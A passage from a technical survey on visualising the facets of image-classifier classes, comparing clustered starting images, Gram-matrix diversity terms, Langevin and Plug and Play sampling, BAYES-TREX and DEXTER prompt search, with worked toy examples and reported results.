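Nguyen and colleagues set *k* by hand and describe finding the true number of facets as an important open question. Some data may have no single true number. In *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors* (2023), the user sets a distance threshold instead of a number of clusters. The images that activate one hidden unit split into general underwater scenes and scuba divers at one threshold, but form a single group at a higher one.

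The features used to compare images also affect which images are grouped together. In *PURE*, Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024) took the 100 photographs that most activated a hidden unit and recorded how much each unit in the previous layer contributed to the activation. Grouping the photographs by these contributions gave more coherent groups, as measured with a separate image network, than grouping them by the activations of the unit's whole layer. A layer's activations depend on everything in the photograph. For example, one unit responded to vegetation on the horizon with or without a boat in the scene, but a boat changed the layer's other activations, which made otherwise similar scenes count as less alike. The same problem could affect the clusters of peppers, because CaffeNet's last hidden layer also carries information about the other 999 classes.

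Dreyer and colleagues still used k-means, usually with *k* = 2. In *DUNE*, Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026) grouped similar contributions with HDBSCAN, which sets the number of groups separately for each unit. Their method then divides the unit's incoming weights among subunits, one per group. The subunits' outputs add up exactly to the original output, so the network's behaviour doesn't change, as it does with Wei and colleagues' masks. In the published examples from an image network, units have between one group, which leaves the unit whole, and eight. Three example units from a language model have 19 or 24 groups.

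Bağcı and colleagues also divided the weights at random, as a control. The random subunits were much less coherent, so the improvement did not come merely from having more units. With the rest of the method unchanged, HDBSCAN did better than k-means on two of three measures of coherence and slightly worse on the third. But the user still has to set a minimum cluster size, and a facet with fewer examples than that can't form its own group.

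### The classifier or the starting image

If a search starts from an average of green pepper photographs and ends with a green pepper, the colour may come from the classifier or from the starting image. The object itself seems to come largely from the classifier. Nguyen and colleagues clustered validation photographs with high ostrich scores. Some clusters consisted of other birds or mostly of wild dogs, cows and giraffes, but searches that started from their averages still produced ostriches.

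The search also changes the details of objects that are already there. Starting from a real photograph of ostriches, it redrew the birds and changed how many there were. A milk can and a cheeseburger came out smaller than their blurred outlines in the averages. These changes count against the researchers' suggestion that the search simply recovers one or more of the 15 photographs hidden in the average. Their other suggestion is that the average provides a general layout of colours, which the search fills in.

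Colour and background are therefore more likely to come from the starting image. Wei and colleagues reconstructed a photograph from its features in the last convolutional layer, starting from copies with their colour channels shuffled. The six resulting images had very different overall colours, although the features differed by less than 1%. A search based on such features is unlikely to correct a wrong colour. The total variation penalty does not correct it either, because adding the same amount to every pixel leaves the differences between neighbours unchanged.

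Starting the search from one cluster at a time could create a false facet. Suppose the two-cluster example had a third coordinate for background brightness, which the score ignores, and the photographs fell into a bright group and a dark group. Without a penalty on brightness, a search from each group would keep the brightness it started with. The two resulting pictures would look like two facets, but the difference between them would not affect the classifier's score.

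CaffeNet's clusters reflect differences that reach its last hidden layer, but the bell pepper score may depend little or not at all on those differences. One could check by starting the bell pepper search from the same average with its colours swapped, or from averages of 15 peppers chosen at random. If the resulting pictures were as varied as the originals, the clustering would be adding little. Nguyen and colleagues report neither test. Their evidence is the pictures, some of which they picked by hand to show the variety.

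This objection applies less to Wei and colleagues' masks, because they can produce different styles without starting from different photographs. But their image prior pulls each part of the picture towards patches of real photographs of the class, so some of the colour and texture comes from those patches. If both styles of orange draw on the same patches, the difference between the styles must come mainly from the masks.

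### Later versions

In *Feature Visualization*, Olah and colleagues wrote that starting from diverse images had "limited success", but did not say where it fell short. The code that Nguyen and colleagues released includes ten ready-made average images for "bell pepper" and ten for "movie theater", but not the program that made the clusters. Anyone can rerun the search from those images, but would have to rebuild the clustering to check whether the same clusters appear.

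*The Mind's Eye* (Stergiou, 2021) applies the recipe to three newer networks, ResNet-50, Wide ResNet-101 and ResNeXt-101. It again uses PCA, t-SNE and k-means, and makes each starting image from the ten photographs nearest to a cluster's centre, with more weight on the closest. But its search also optimises the image to match the average features of those ten photographs, and it maximises the most active features of a layer instead of a class score. The results, for classes such as "banana" and "screw", are again pictures without measurements. They show that the recipe can be run on deeper networks, but they do not test whether clustered starts alone reveal facets of a class.

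Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) moved the facet from the starting image into the quantity being maximised. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, they studied CLIP, a network that learns to match images with text. They observe that a search on a unit with several facets often draws them all at once, which makes no sense as a picture, or shows only one. To select a facet, they collect images on a theme, such as faces or buildings, and train a simple linear classifier to tell these from other photographs by their features in an earlier layer. If *g*(*x*) denotes those features, *f* computes the unit's value from them and *w* holds the linear classifier's weights, the search maximises

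$$f(g(x)) + w^{\top}\big(g(x) \odot \nabla f(g(x))\big)$$

where ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The gradient of *f* reduces the influence of features that do not affect the unit. In the four-ReLU example, let *w* be 1 for the unit that responds to the right, −1 for the one that responds to the left and 0 for the other two. The added term is then 3$x_1$. It exactly cancels the pull to the left, so with λ = 1 the left-hand peak disappears and every search ends on the right.

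The facet no longer depends on the search staying near its starting image. However, the user has to choose the themes in advance, so the method can show how a unit responds to faces or buildings but will not reveal a facet the user did not think to look for.

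## Adding a term that forces the images to differ

Clustered starting images require the training photographs, but *Feature Visualization* describes a way to get variety from the network alone. The method optimises several images at once and adds a term to the objective that grows as the images become less alike.

### What a Gram matrix keeps

The term compares the images in a hidden convolutional layer. Such a layer consists of channels, each of which records how strongly one pattern is present at every position in the image. For a single image, the Gram matrix has one entry for each pair of channels *i* and *j*:

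$$G_{ij} = \sum_{x,y} A_i(x,y)\, A_j(x,y)$$

where $A_i(x,y)$ is the response of channel *i* at position (*x*, *y*). An entry is large if both channels respond strongly in the same places. The diversity term adds up the cosine similarities between the matrices of all pairs of images *a* and *b*, with a minus sign:

$$C = -\sum_{a \neq b} \frac{g_a \cdot g_b}{\lVert g_a \rVert \, \lVert g_b \rVert}$$

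Here $g_a$ is the Gram matrix of image *a*, written as one long list. The search maximises the usual activations plus *C* times a weight.

A Gram matrix records which patterns occur together but not where. Suppose a layer has two positions, left and right, and two channels, one for red and one for curved edges. A red curve on the left gives a matrix of four 1s, and so does a red curve on the right, so the similarity of these two images is 1. An image with red on the left and a curve on the right gives a matrix with 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere, and its similarity to either of the other images is 0.71.

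The idea comes from *Texture Synthesis Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, in which Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2015) started from noise and searched for an image with the same Gram matrices as a given one. When the given image was a photograph of a scene, the result kept local details but scrambled the overall arrangement. Style transfer, which repaints a photograph in the manner of a painting, uses the same matrices. The documentation of Lucent, a feature visualisation package, describes the diversity term as "penalizing style similarity instead of encouraging it".

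Gram matrices keep most of the information needed to predict the label. Gatys and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the Gram matrices of a late layer, and the right label was among its top five for 87.7% of new photographs, compared with 88.6% for the full network. But images with different Gram matrices may still look like the same kind of thing to a person. In *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks*, De Paolis, Anselmi and colleagues (2026) clustered the Gram matrices of 5,640 pictures of textures in 12 networks. People had sorted the pictures into 47 categories, such as "striped" and "woven". Identifying the category takes about 5.5 bits of information, and the clusters provided at most about 2.7.

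The examples in *Feature Visualization* are all hidden units. An ordinary search on one of them produced a picture with eyes and downward curves, like the top of a dog's head. With the diversity term, some pictures had no eyes and one had upward curves, which suggested that the unit responds mainly to fur. The photographs that activated the unit were broadly consistent with this, and included a spoon with a similar colour and texture. The term produced several kinds of ball for another unit, and cats, foxes and cars for a third.

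### Two copies, then three

A point in the plane has no channels, so the two-cluster example measures difference by the distance between the two closest copies. The search maximises the sum of the penalised scores, with λ = 1, plus a weight μ times that distance. Near each peak, the penalised score is almost exactly a constant minus the squared distance from the peak, so the best positions are easy to work out.

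| Clusters in class A | Copies | Best positions when μ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 2 | (−2, 2) and (2, 2) |
| Two | 3 | (−1.5, 2), about (1, 2) and (2, 2) |
| Right-hand cluster only | 2 | (1, 2) and (2, 2) |

Two copies separate into the two clusters, each half a unit beyond its peak. A third copy has to share a cluster with one of them, and the term pushes those two to opposite sides of the peak. They could separate in almost any direction with the same drop in class score. If $x_1$ is the colour of a pepper, the three pictures show a green pepper, a red one and a slightly less red one.

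In the last row, the class has only one facet, but the two copies still end up apart, with a gap equal to μ. The user therefore decides how many different images there will be and how different they are, regardless of how many facets the class has.

When the search began from clusters, duplicate results were a sign of too many groups. The diversity term removes this sign by making the duplicates differ. Setting μ to zero at the end and continuing the search could restore it. In the example, the copies at (1, 2) and (2, 2) would both return to (1.5, 2).

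The term can also fail to reveal an existing facet. If two copies start on the right at the same height, one of them crosses to the left only if μ is more than about 1.72, the steepest slope it has to descend on the way. With μ = 1, both stay on the right.

### The 90% rule

Cadena, Weis and colleagues (2018), in *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks*, set the weight by how much it lowers the activation. They optimised batches of images for single units, with a learned image prior and a fixed norm, and measured distance by the features in the preceding layer. Like the worked example, their objective uses only the distance between the closest pair. They warn that a high average distance can come from images bunched into two opposite groups. In the two-cluster example, a small reward for the sum of squared distances would leave the third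 copy exactly on top of one of the others.

*Feature Visualization* also sums over pairs, but it sums cosine similarities. In *Beyond Pairwise Repulsion*, Lee et al. (2026) make a related objection about text-to-image diffusion models, arguing that such sums respond only weakly when a whole batch varies in just a few ways. They instead use the determinant of a different Gram matrix that compares samples instead of channels. This determinant is zero whenever one sample's features are a combination of the others'.

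To test their method, Cadena and colleagues simulated a complex cell, a neuron that responds to stripes of a certain width and direction wherever they fall. The simulated cell responded slightly more strongly to stripes in one position. Without the diversity term, four of six searches gave the same image, but when the term was given a suitable weight, the six images covered the full range of positions evenly.

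For real networks, they tried weights for this term from 0.02 to 20.48, doubling each time, and kept the largest one for which the mean activation stayed above 90% of the maximum. They chose the 90% threshold by looking at the images. In one early layer of VGG-19, an ImageNet classifier, the weights chosen this way at least doubled the distance between the two closest images for every unit, and increased it up to a hundredfold for some. Units in a network with random parameters allowed much less variety, so VGG-19 must have learned most of its tolerance for variety. Early units in ResNet-50 also allowed less variety on average than those in VGG-19.

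Much of this variety is continuous. One unit responded to a dark grid at any position or angle, so its diverse images are samples from that range, not separate kinds of grid. Early units are also simpler than classes, and the 90% rule has three problems when applied to class scores.

A threshold set as a percentage of the maximum is meaningful only if zero is. For a hidden ReLU, zero means that the unit is off, but for class scores it is arbitrary, because adding a constant to all of them leaves the probabilities unchanged. In the two-cluster example with λ = 1, the maximising input scores 7.3, so a 90% threshold is 6.6. If both classes' scores were 100 higher, the threshold would be 96.6, which is −3.4 on the original scale, and the classifier assigns points with that score to B.

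A set of images can also have a good mean score and still include a poor image. The copies at (1, 2) and (2, 2) score 5.8 and 8.8, which gives a mean of 7.3, the same mean as at the peak. The third problem is that the rule keeps the images close to the maximum, which may itself be atypical. With λ = 0.1, 90% of the maximising input's score is still 19 standard deviations above the average for real members. If real photographs are available, a threshold based on their scores would avoid the first and third problems.

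Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, dealt with the problem of the mean by requiring every image to reach 85% of the maximum. They trained a network to predict how neurons in a mouse's visual cortex respond to pictures, then made 20 varied images for each neuron. When they showed these images to the mice, the neurons responded about 75% as strongly as they did to their single best image, fairly close to the predicted 85%. They also searched 41 million pieces of photographs for ones predicted to reach the same 85%. Only 37% of neurons had more than 20 such pieces. The pieces closely resembled the artificial images but were less varied, so the artificial sets seem to show the right kind of variation but exaggerate its extent.

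### Attraction and repulsion

Nikolaidis, Kristiansen and colleagues (2019), in *Learning from Higher-Layer Feature Visualizations*, looked for variety in the images generated for whole classes. The medical recordings that interested them were private, so they wanted to train a new classifier, the student, using only images generated from an existing one, the teacher. A small generator network turned random noise into images, and they adjusted its weights to raise the teacher's output for a class.

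Restarting the generator with new random weights did not give enough variety. In a test of 1,000 restarts, its first images all fell in the same class region. Nikolaidis and colleagues therefore added a step before the maximisation. For a random number of steps, the search changes the image to raise or lower the teacher's outputs for a random set of classes. It then maximises the output for the chosen class, usually until it exceeds 0.99. This procedure only varies the starting points and, unlike the diversity term, never compares one image with another.

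The procedure would not help in the two-cluster example, because small steps that raise or lower either class's score never take a point across the line $x_1 = 0$. A third class on the red side, such as tomatoes, could let a search cross the line, so the procedure's results depend on which other classes the classifier has.

The main test used handwritten digits. A student with the teacher's design learned from 60,000 generated images and classified 95.5% of real digits correctly, compared with 99.3% when trained on real ones. With twice as many images, more varied thresholds and the teacher's full probabilities as labels, it reached 98.1%. Students of other kinds did much worse. A simple network without convolutions reached 48.9%, a support vector machine 39.7% and a random forest 23.2%.

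The student's 95.5% suggests that the images covered much of what the teacher had learned. It is weak evidence about facets, because Nikolaidis and colleagues did not count the kinds of digit in their images or train a student without the extra step. In another run, they pushed the images away from the hidden features of real digits, and the student still reached 94.3%. Varied starting points evidently don't make the images recognisable, since five people gave generated CIFAR-10 images the teacher's label only 16% to 40% of the time but labelled 84% to 93% of real photographs correctly.

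### Unnatural differences

Olah and colleagues acknowledge two faults in their diversity term. The pressure to differ can cause unrelated details, such as eyes, to appear, and it can make the images differ in unnatural ways. In the ball example, one might want footballs clearly separated from golf and tennis balls, but the images did not separate them that way.

The two-cluster example suggests one way this happens. In the four-ReLU network, the features of the cluster centres are (9, 0, 8, 0) and (0, 9, 8, 0), with a cosine similarity of 0.44. All of that similarity comes from the third feature, the pepper-like shape both facets share, so a penalty on cosine similarity can weaken this shape. At (3, 0) and (−3, 0) the similarity is 0, and the classifier still assigns both points to A. But each point is two standard deviations from its cluster's centre, and the pictures would differ more than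 real red and green peppers do because they would be less like peppers.

Clustering real images avoids this, because the differences between the groups already exist in the data. Olah and colleagues agree that such methods can split a feature more naturally, but add that they may be less helpful for understanding how a network will behave on different data. A diversity term can reveal a response that no training photograph would, such as a response to a kind of ball missing from the dataset. The user then needs photographs to check whether an unexpected picture shows a real facet or an artefact.

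### Recent class inversion

Diversity terms have reached whole classes through network inversion, in which a generator learns to produce images that a classifier gives a requested label. Suhail and Sethi (2024), in *Network Inversion of Convolutional Neural Nets*, report that training on the label alone leads to mode collapse, where the generator produces little variety. They added a penalty on the average cosine similarity between the features of the *N* images in a batch:

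$$\frac{1}{N(N-1)} \sum_{i \neq j} \cos \theta_{ij}$$

where $\theta_{ij}$ is the angle between the features of images *i* and *j*. A heavier penalty gave more variety both within and between classes, but they judged this by eye and left measurement to later work.

A follow-up paper, *Network Inversion for Generating Confidently Classified Counterfeits* (Suhail and Sethi, 2025), also pushes the features of different images towards being orthogonal (a cosine similarity of 0). On four small-image datasets, including CIFAR-10, the classifiers were almost perfectly confident in images that looked distinctly different from the training data. The method was meant to produce such images, since the paper is about misplaced confidence. As with the fooling images of 2014, images can be varied and confidently classified without showing real facets of the class.

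Two papers get variety in other ways. Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Close Shortcut Wins Long*, train students from generated images, as Nikolaidis and colleagues did. They randomly rescale the coarse and fine detail in the generator's features and mix it between classes, rather than pushing images apart. They report that this can distort the meaning and structure of the images, and they add a second training task to stabilise the generator. *Soft Label Pruning and Quantization for Large-Scale Dataset Distillation* (2026) measures variety by the cosine similarity of features within a class, and obtains it by matching statistics of real images from each class. It also measures how far the synthetic images as a whole depart from the real data, which a diversity term does not measure.

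## Sampling members of a class instead of maximising its score

A diversity term pushes images apart even when a class has only one facet. Sampling members of the class at random avoids this problem because the samples vary only as much as the class does. But a classifier contains no information about how common an input is, so sampling also needs a model of the data. The variety in the samples may then come mostly from that model.

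### The most probable member and a random one

We can factor the joint probability of an image *x* and a class *c* as *p*(*x*) *p*(*c* | *x*) or as *p*(*c*) *p*(*x* | *c*). Setting the two equal and dividing by *p*(*c*) gives

$$p(x \mid c) = \frac{p(x)\, p(c \mid x)}{p(c)} \propto p(x)\, p(c \mid x)$$

The denominator is the overall share of the class. It is the same for every image, so it doesn't affect which images are more probable than others.

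In the two-cluster example, this product is half the density of A at every point. A search that maximises it again ends at one of the two cluster centres. A good model of the data therefore solves the problem of distance in the plane, but each search still finds only one facet.

Half of the random draws from the same product fall in each cluster. If 90% of class A belonged to the right-hand cluster, about 90% of the draws would fall there.

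The height of a peak doesn't reliably show how common a facet is, because it also depends on how tightly the members cluster. Suppose 80% of class A lay in a cluster with a standard deviation of 3 in each direction, and 20% in one with a standard deviation of 1. The smaller facet's peak would be more than twice as high. With 150,528 independent coordinates, a facet whose members varied 1% less in each coordinate would have its peak raised by a factor of more than 10^650. The most probable image could then easily come from a very rare facet.

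Sampling also produces inputs at a typical distance from the centre of a high-dimensional class. The centre of a standard Gaussian in 150,528 dimensions is atypical because real members lie about 388 from it, and a random draw does too.

Sampling can still miss rare facets. If a facet makes up 1% of a class, 100 independent draws will miss it about 37% of the time, and 300 draws about 5% of the time.

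### Small steps with added noise

For images, nobody can draw from *p*(*x* | *c*) directly. The usual approach is Markov chain Monte Carlo, which builds a chain of images, each a random modification of the one before. The rules for the modifications make a long enough chain visit each region in proportion to its probability. The Langevin method uses the step

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \frac{\sigma^2}{2} \nabla \log p(x_t \mid c) + N(0, \sigma^2)$$

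where the last term is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every coordinate. Without the noise, this is ordinary gradient ascent. The proportions are exact only in the limit of very small steps, unless the method also rejects some of the steps according to a further rule.

A chain can take a long time to move between facets. In the two-cluster example with σ = 0.1, a chain that starts at one cluster centre takes about 29,000 steps on average to reach the other, because it must cross the gap where members are 45 times less dense. A much shorter run would probably show a single facet, as a search does. Running many short chains helps if they start on both sides of the gap, but the proportion of samples from each facet then depends on the starting points.

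The noise also has to match the step size. If the gradient is multiplied by ε and the noise has standard deviation τ, a chain with small steps samples from the density raised to the power 2ε/τ². In the formula above, this power is 1. Halving τ without changing ε raises it to 4, which makes each cluster half as wide and the midpoint about four million times less dense than the centres. As the noise approaches zero, sampling turns into maximisation.

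### Plug and Play Generative Networks

Nguyen, Clune and colleagues (2016), in *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, applied this kind of sampling to ImageNet classes. They replaced log *p*(*x* | *c*) with its two parts and gave each part its own multiplier:

$$\Delta x = \epsilon_1 \nabla_x \log p(x) + \epsilon_2 \nabla_x \log p(c \mid x) + \epsilon_3\, \xi$$

Here Δ*x* is the change to the image at each step, and ξ is Gaussian noise with variance 1 in every coordinate. The ε₁ term moves the image towards realistic images of any kind, the ε₂ term moves it towards the chosen class, and the ε₃ term adds noise so that the chain explores different images. Several earlier methods amount to dropping or simplifying some of these terms.

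| Method | What it changes | ε₁ (realism) | ε₂ (class) | ε₃ (noise) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search without an image prior | Pixels | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Search with a squared-norm penalty | Pixels | λ | 1 | 0 |
| The earlier generator method | Generator code | λ | 1 | 0 |
| Plug and Play, final version | Generator code | 10⁻⁵ | 1 | 10⁻¹⁷ |

The earlier generator method, by some of the same researchers, adjusts the input of an image generator until the resulting image gets a high class score, while penalising large values in the input. This input, or code, is a list of 4,096 numbers. The researchers trained the generator to reconstruct photographs from the features in one of AlexNet's late layers, so each code is a set of such features.

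Its images look natural but vary little. For "cardoon", a thistle-like plant, nearly all showed a close-up against a green background, with small differences in the angle and the number of flowers. They closely matched the nine training photographs with the highest cardoon scores. A user can get different settings by maximising two classes at once, but has to think of the second class. Nguyen and colleagues describe in their 2019 survey how combining "candles" with "castle" gave something like a castle on fire, and combining it with "piano" gave a candle on a piano.

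Plug and Play keeps the generator and replaces the penalty with a learned model of which codes are realistic. The model is a denoising autoencoder, a network that learns to remove noise from its input. If the noise has a small variance η² and *R*(*x*) is the cleaned-up version of *x*, then

$$\frac{\partial \log p(x)}{\partial x} \approx \frac{R(x) - x}{\eta^2}$$

The right-hand cluster shows why. Suppose its members receive noise with standard deviation 0.1, and a noisy point has a first coordinate of 4. The best guess at the original value is 3.990, slightly closer to the cluster's centre at 3. Dividing the difference of −0.0099 by the noise variance of 0.01 gives −0.99, close to the true gradient of −1.

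The first attempt sampled pixels directly, but the images became blurry and hardly changed over hundreds of steps. Adding an autoencoder for the generator's input codes sped up the chain but left the images much like those of the earlier method. The version that worked best uses the generator to turn a code into an image, then AlexNet to turn that image back into a code.

With this version, the cardoon images came closer to a random selection of photographs from the class. The results depended heavily on ε₁, the strength of the realism term. For "planetarium", the chain did not move to new images when ε₁ was zero, moved from one planetarium to another at small values, and produced generic images unrelated to the class at large values.

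The samples were still less varied and less realistic than photographs by every measure in the paper. Nguyen and colleagues compared pairs of images from the same class using MS-SSIM, a measure of structural similarity at several scales, where lower scores mean more variety. The average was 0.23 for the samples and 0.10 for photographs. The samples were more varied than the least varied real class in 829 of 1,000 classes, compared with 999 for photographs. These figures do not measure the number of facets, since two red peppers in different positions also differ in structure. The paper gives no such figures for the earlier generator method, so the evidence of improvement over it comes from the pictures.

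Some of the pictures also come from a filtered set. For "volcano", the researchers ran ten chains of 200 steps, discarded every image with a class probability below 0.97 and chose 400 of the rest at random. The 400 include dormant and erupting volcanoes, with one peak or two, above forests or glaciers. But such a filter can remove a whole facet. For example, it would discard one of the pictures made from clustered starts, because CaffeNet ranked "custard apple" above "grocery store" for that picture.

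The final version is also hard to justify as sampling, because its noise of 10⁻¹⁷ is practically zero. By the rule above, a chain with so little noise should climb to a peak and stay there, so something else must move it between images, perhaps steps too large for it to settle. The researchers chose this amount because more noise often made the images worse without reliably speeding up the chain. They also trained this version's autoencoder without noise, so the gradient formula no longer strictly applies. The method produces varied pictures, but nothing guarantees that facets appear in the right proportions.

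### Variety from the generator or the classifier

Even perfect sampling can show variety that the classifier ignores. Suppose the classifier in the two-cluster example used only the second coordinate, the shape of the pepper, and scored class A as $4x_2$. If we multiplied its probabilities by the true *p*(*x*) and sampled, about 97% of the draws would be members of A, split equally between the red and green clusters, even though the classifier would have no information about colour.

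For any facet *f*, its share of the samples is

$$p(f \mid c) = \frac{p(f)\, \bar{P}_f}{p(c)}$$

where *p*(*f*) is the facet's share of all the data and $\bar{P}_f$ is the average class probability over its members. The classifier affects the result only through $\bar{P}_f$. If it is equally sure of red and green peppers, their relative shares depend entirely on the data model. If the two colours are equally common but the average probability is 1 for red and 0.5 for green, two thirds of the sampled peppers will be red.

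The source of the variety in the samples matters to anyone using them to study the classifier. In Plug and Play, the generator learned from the ImageNet photographs, and both the generator and the classifier depend on AlexNet. Much of the variety in the cardoons could therefore come from the generator. The samples will also miss any facet that the generator cannot draw, even if the classifier would recognise it with certainty.

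In their 2019 survey, Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear whether a feature in such a picture comes from the image prior, the network or both. They also describe an experiment that separates the two for colour. They trained CaffeNet on photographs with swapped colour channels, then ran the earlier generator method on it. The generated images had the swapped colours, so the classifier must have determined the colours. In similar tests, the generator also produced blurry and cut-up images, so it does not force every picture to look natural.

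As another control, the Plug and Play researchers kept the generator but switched to a network that classifies scenes. The generator then produced alleys and hotel rooms, which were not among the generator's training classes. This shows that the classifier directs the subject of the picture, but not that it accounts for the variety within a subject. To test whether it accounts for variety in colour, one could give the classifier greyscale copies of the generated images during sampling. If the sampled peppers still came in as many colours, the generator would be supplying them.

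Real photographs provide a more direct check on faults suggested by generated images, because the check doesn't depend on the generator. The survey describes a search for images that a captioning network would describe as a bird on a branch, which produced pictures of branches without birds. The researchers then removed the bird from a real photograph, and the network still mentioned a bird in its caption, which confirmed the fault.

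*Explaining in Diffusion* (Kazimi, Allada and Yanardag, 2024) automates this kind of edit. It uses a diffusion model to change one attribute of an image at a time, for example by adding a beard, and ranks the attributes by their effect on the classifier's output. For an age classifier, it can compare the effects of different types of beard. Recolouring a red pepper green in this way would measure how much the colour affects the score. But a vision-language model proposes the attributes, so a facet missing from its list goes untested. The diffusion model may also change other parts of the image.

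### Sampling at a chosen confidence

*BAYES-TREX* makes the data model an explicit choice and samples inputs that receive any chosen class probability, including ambiguous inputs. Its forerunner, *Sampling Prediction-Matching Examples in Neural Networks* (Booth, Shah and colleagues, 2020), began with artificial images that need no learned generator. Each image is a triangle on top of a rectangle. A wide rectangle with a short triangle looks like a house, and a narrow rectangle looks like a rocket. Three numbers determine each image, and the researchers set the distributions of these numbers.

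They trained a classifier on these images and sampled images to which it gave equal probabilities of "house" and "rocket". Most samples had either proportions between those of a house and a rocket or extreme measurements, such as a very low rectangle. Because the researchers knew the true distribution, an imperfect generator cannot explain why there were two kinds.

For handwritten digits, they had to learn the distribution, and they tried two generators. With each, they sampled images to which the classifier assigned equal probability for all ten digits. A variational autoencoder (VAE), which tends to produce soft images, gave faint digits overlaid on one another. A generative adversarial network (GAN), which produces sharper images, gave strokes that looked handwritten but were not digits, and fewer than ten of its samples were distinct. The classifier and the target were the same in both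 cases, so the difference in appearance came from the generators.

Booth, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *BAYES-TREX*, developed the method further. If a generator *g* turns a code *z* into an image and $f_c$ is the probability of class *c*, the method samples codes from

$$p(z)\, \exp\left(-\frac{(u^* - f_c(g(z)))^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

where *u*\* is the target probability. The images that match a target exactly may be so rare that a chain would never find them, so the method also accepts near misses. The researchers set σ to 0.05.

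Setting a target of 1 is stricter than sampling members of the class. When we sample from *p*(*x* | *c*), a facet with a class probability of 0.8 keeps 80% of its weight, but with a target of 1 it keeps only 0.03%.

For an ambiguous image, two classes should each have a probability of about 0.5. In the two-cluster example, such points lie along the boundary between A and B. The most probable are near (1.6, 0.1) and (−1.6, 0.1), between B's centre and each of A's clusters, so the ambiguous inputs also have two facets. The point (100, −73.7) is equally ambiguous, but the data source would never produce it.

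Booth and colleagues checked whether the classifier assigned their samples the intended probabilities. For the digit 4, with a target of 1, the average was 1.00. For images balanced between 1 and 7, it was 0.49 for each digit. For "two blue spheres" in CLEVR, a set of computer-drawn scenes of simple objects, it was only 0.89, with a standard deviation of 0.25. These checks do not show whether a chain found every kind of image with the right probability, and the researchers leave measuring that to later work.

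Sampling with a VAE produced ambiguous images for 38 of the 45 pairs of digits and 28 of the 45 pairs of clothing types. The 10,000 test images in each dataset included ambiguous images for only 10 digit pairs and 12 clothing pairs. Some searches with the VAE failed, including the one for an image between 0 and 7, and searches with a GAN rarely succeeded. Either the GAN made sampling difficult, or the classifier was rarely unsure about sharp images.

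To find out which, the researchers kept the GAN and trained a new classifier to split its probability equally between each digit and the next one. Sampling now succeeded for all ten pairs, so they concluded that the original classifier had caused the earlier failures. Only the classifier changed, which makes this a good control for the objection that the generator was responsible. The result also shows that the chain can find ambiguous images when they are common, though it might still miss rare ones.

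Sampling from data that exclude a class can also reveal the classifier's mistakes. One CLEVR scene contained only cubes and cylinders, but the classifier assigned 97.1% confidence to its containing one sphere. Removing a small red cylinder lowered this to 0.1%, so the cylinder was responsible. The method had found an unexpected kind of input that the classifier assigns to the class.

### Learning a prompt for a diffusion model

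*DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) searches for words instead of images. It starts with a phrase such as "a picture of a", followed by one or more blanks. BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words, predicts a word for each blank, and the diffusion model Stable Diffusion generates an image from the completed phrase. The classifier then computes the probability that the image belongs to the target class. The gradient passes back through all three networks to a short list of numbers that influences BERT's predictions, and the search adjusts only those numbers.

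The gradient was too weak on its own, so the method also stores the words that gave the best average results and trains the list of numbers to make BERT predict those words. After the search, a language model can describe the generated images and write a report on what the classifier seems to use.

The researchers tested the prompts on 30 ImageNet classes. In half of them, people had judged all five of the classifier's most important features to be part of the object. In the other half, all five were incidental, like the features for "dog sled", none of which shows a sled. The table gives the average number of images out of 100 that the classifier assigned to the target class.

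| Source of the prompt | Classes with incidental features | Classes with object features |
|---|---|---|
| Class name alone | 43.1 | 86.4 |
| Description by ChatGPT | 41.2 | 78.5 |
| DiffExplainer | 33.2 | 47.7 |
| DEXTER | 63.0 | 87.9 |

DiffExplainer, an earlier method, optimises a prompt made of numbers instead of words. DEXTER's advantage over the class name comes almost entirely from classes with incidental features, where naming the object leaves out much of what the classifier responds to.

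In a study, 100 people compared generated images with photographs in which a heat map marked the area that activated a hidden feature, and chose the kind of similarity they saw, if any. They reported a shared concept or context more often for DEXTER, and a shared shape, colour or texture more often for DiffExplainer. They chose "none" less often for DEXTER. The study concerned hidden features and did not test whether the images covered several facets.

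The same people rated reports on classifiers that distinguished people in their twenties from people in their fifties. The researchers had trained one classifier on data with too many men in the younger group and too many women in the older one, and another on balanced data. The reports averaged 4.0 out of 5. But participants learned from the question whether there was a gender bias, so the ratings do not show that the reports would have revealed it to someone who did not already know. The report on the younger group in the biased data mentioned the excess of men only as a slight tendency. It also listed suspected biases in skin tone and facial features that the researchers had not introduced.

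A test on photographs gives stronger evidence. In the Waterbirds dataset, most waterbirds appear in front of water and most landbirds in front of land. For a classifier trained on these data, DEXTER produced "seas", "sea", "lake" and "harbor" for waterbirds, and "fence", "woods", "jungle" and "backyard" for landbirds, none of which names a bird. The researchers used the words to sort the training photographs by background, then trained a new classifier to do well on every group. Its accuracy on the worst group was 90.5%, compared with 62.6% after ordinary training and 92.4% for the best competing method, which used the data throughout. DEXTER found the words without using photographs, but sorting and retraining required them.

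One prompt can produce many different images, because the diffusion model starts each from new noise. But optimising the prompt for its average score does not favour prompts that cover several facets. If a prompt produces a mixture of red and green peppers, its average score lies between the averages for the two colours, so it cannot exceed the score of a prompt for the higher-scoring colour alone. If the two averages are equal, prompts for red, green and a mixture all score the same.

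The Waterbirds words came from four runs for each class. Before each run, the researchers excluded the words they had already found. Like a diversity term, this forces the results to differ, but they need not represent different facets of the class, as with "seas" and "sea".

In another experiment, the researchers added the most prominent visual cue from each report to a prompt with the class name. The average number of recognised images rose from 64.7 to 81.1 out of 100, but for "bubble" the number fell by 5. They explain that the cue was correct but applied only to some bubbles. This suggests that a cue can be faithful to the classifier and still describe only part of the class.

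Carnemolla and colleagues also tested whether the other networks could bias the result. They started the search with a misleading word, such as "lion" for the class "tiger". The final prompts worked about as well as before (76.8 recognised images instead of 75.4), so the search can evidently recover from a bad start. But BERT and Stable Diffusion were the same in both conditions, so the test can't detect a bias that they introduce in every run. If Stable Diffusion drew nearly all bell peppers red, the images would be mostly red from any starting word. Repeating the search with a different image generator would be a better test.

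### Stronger guidance and lost variety

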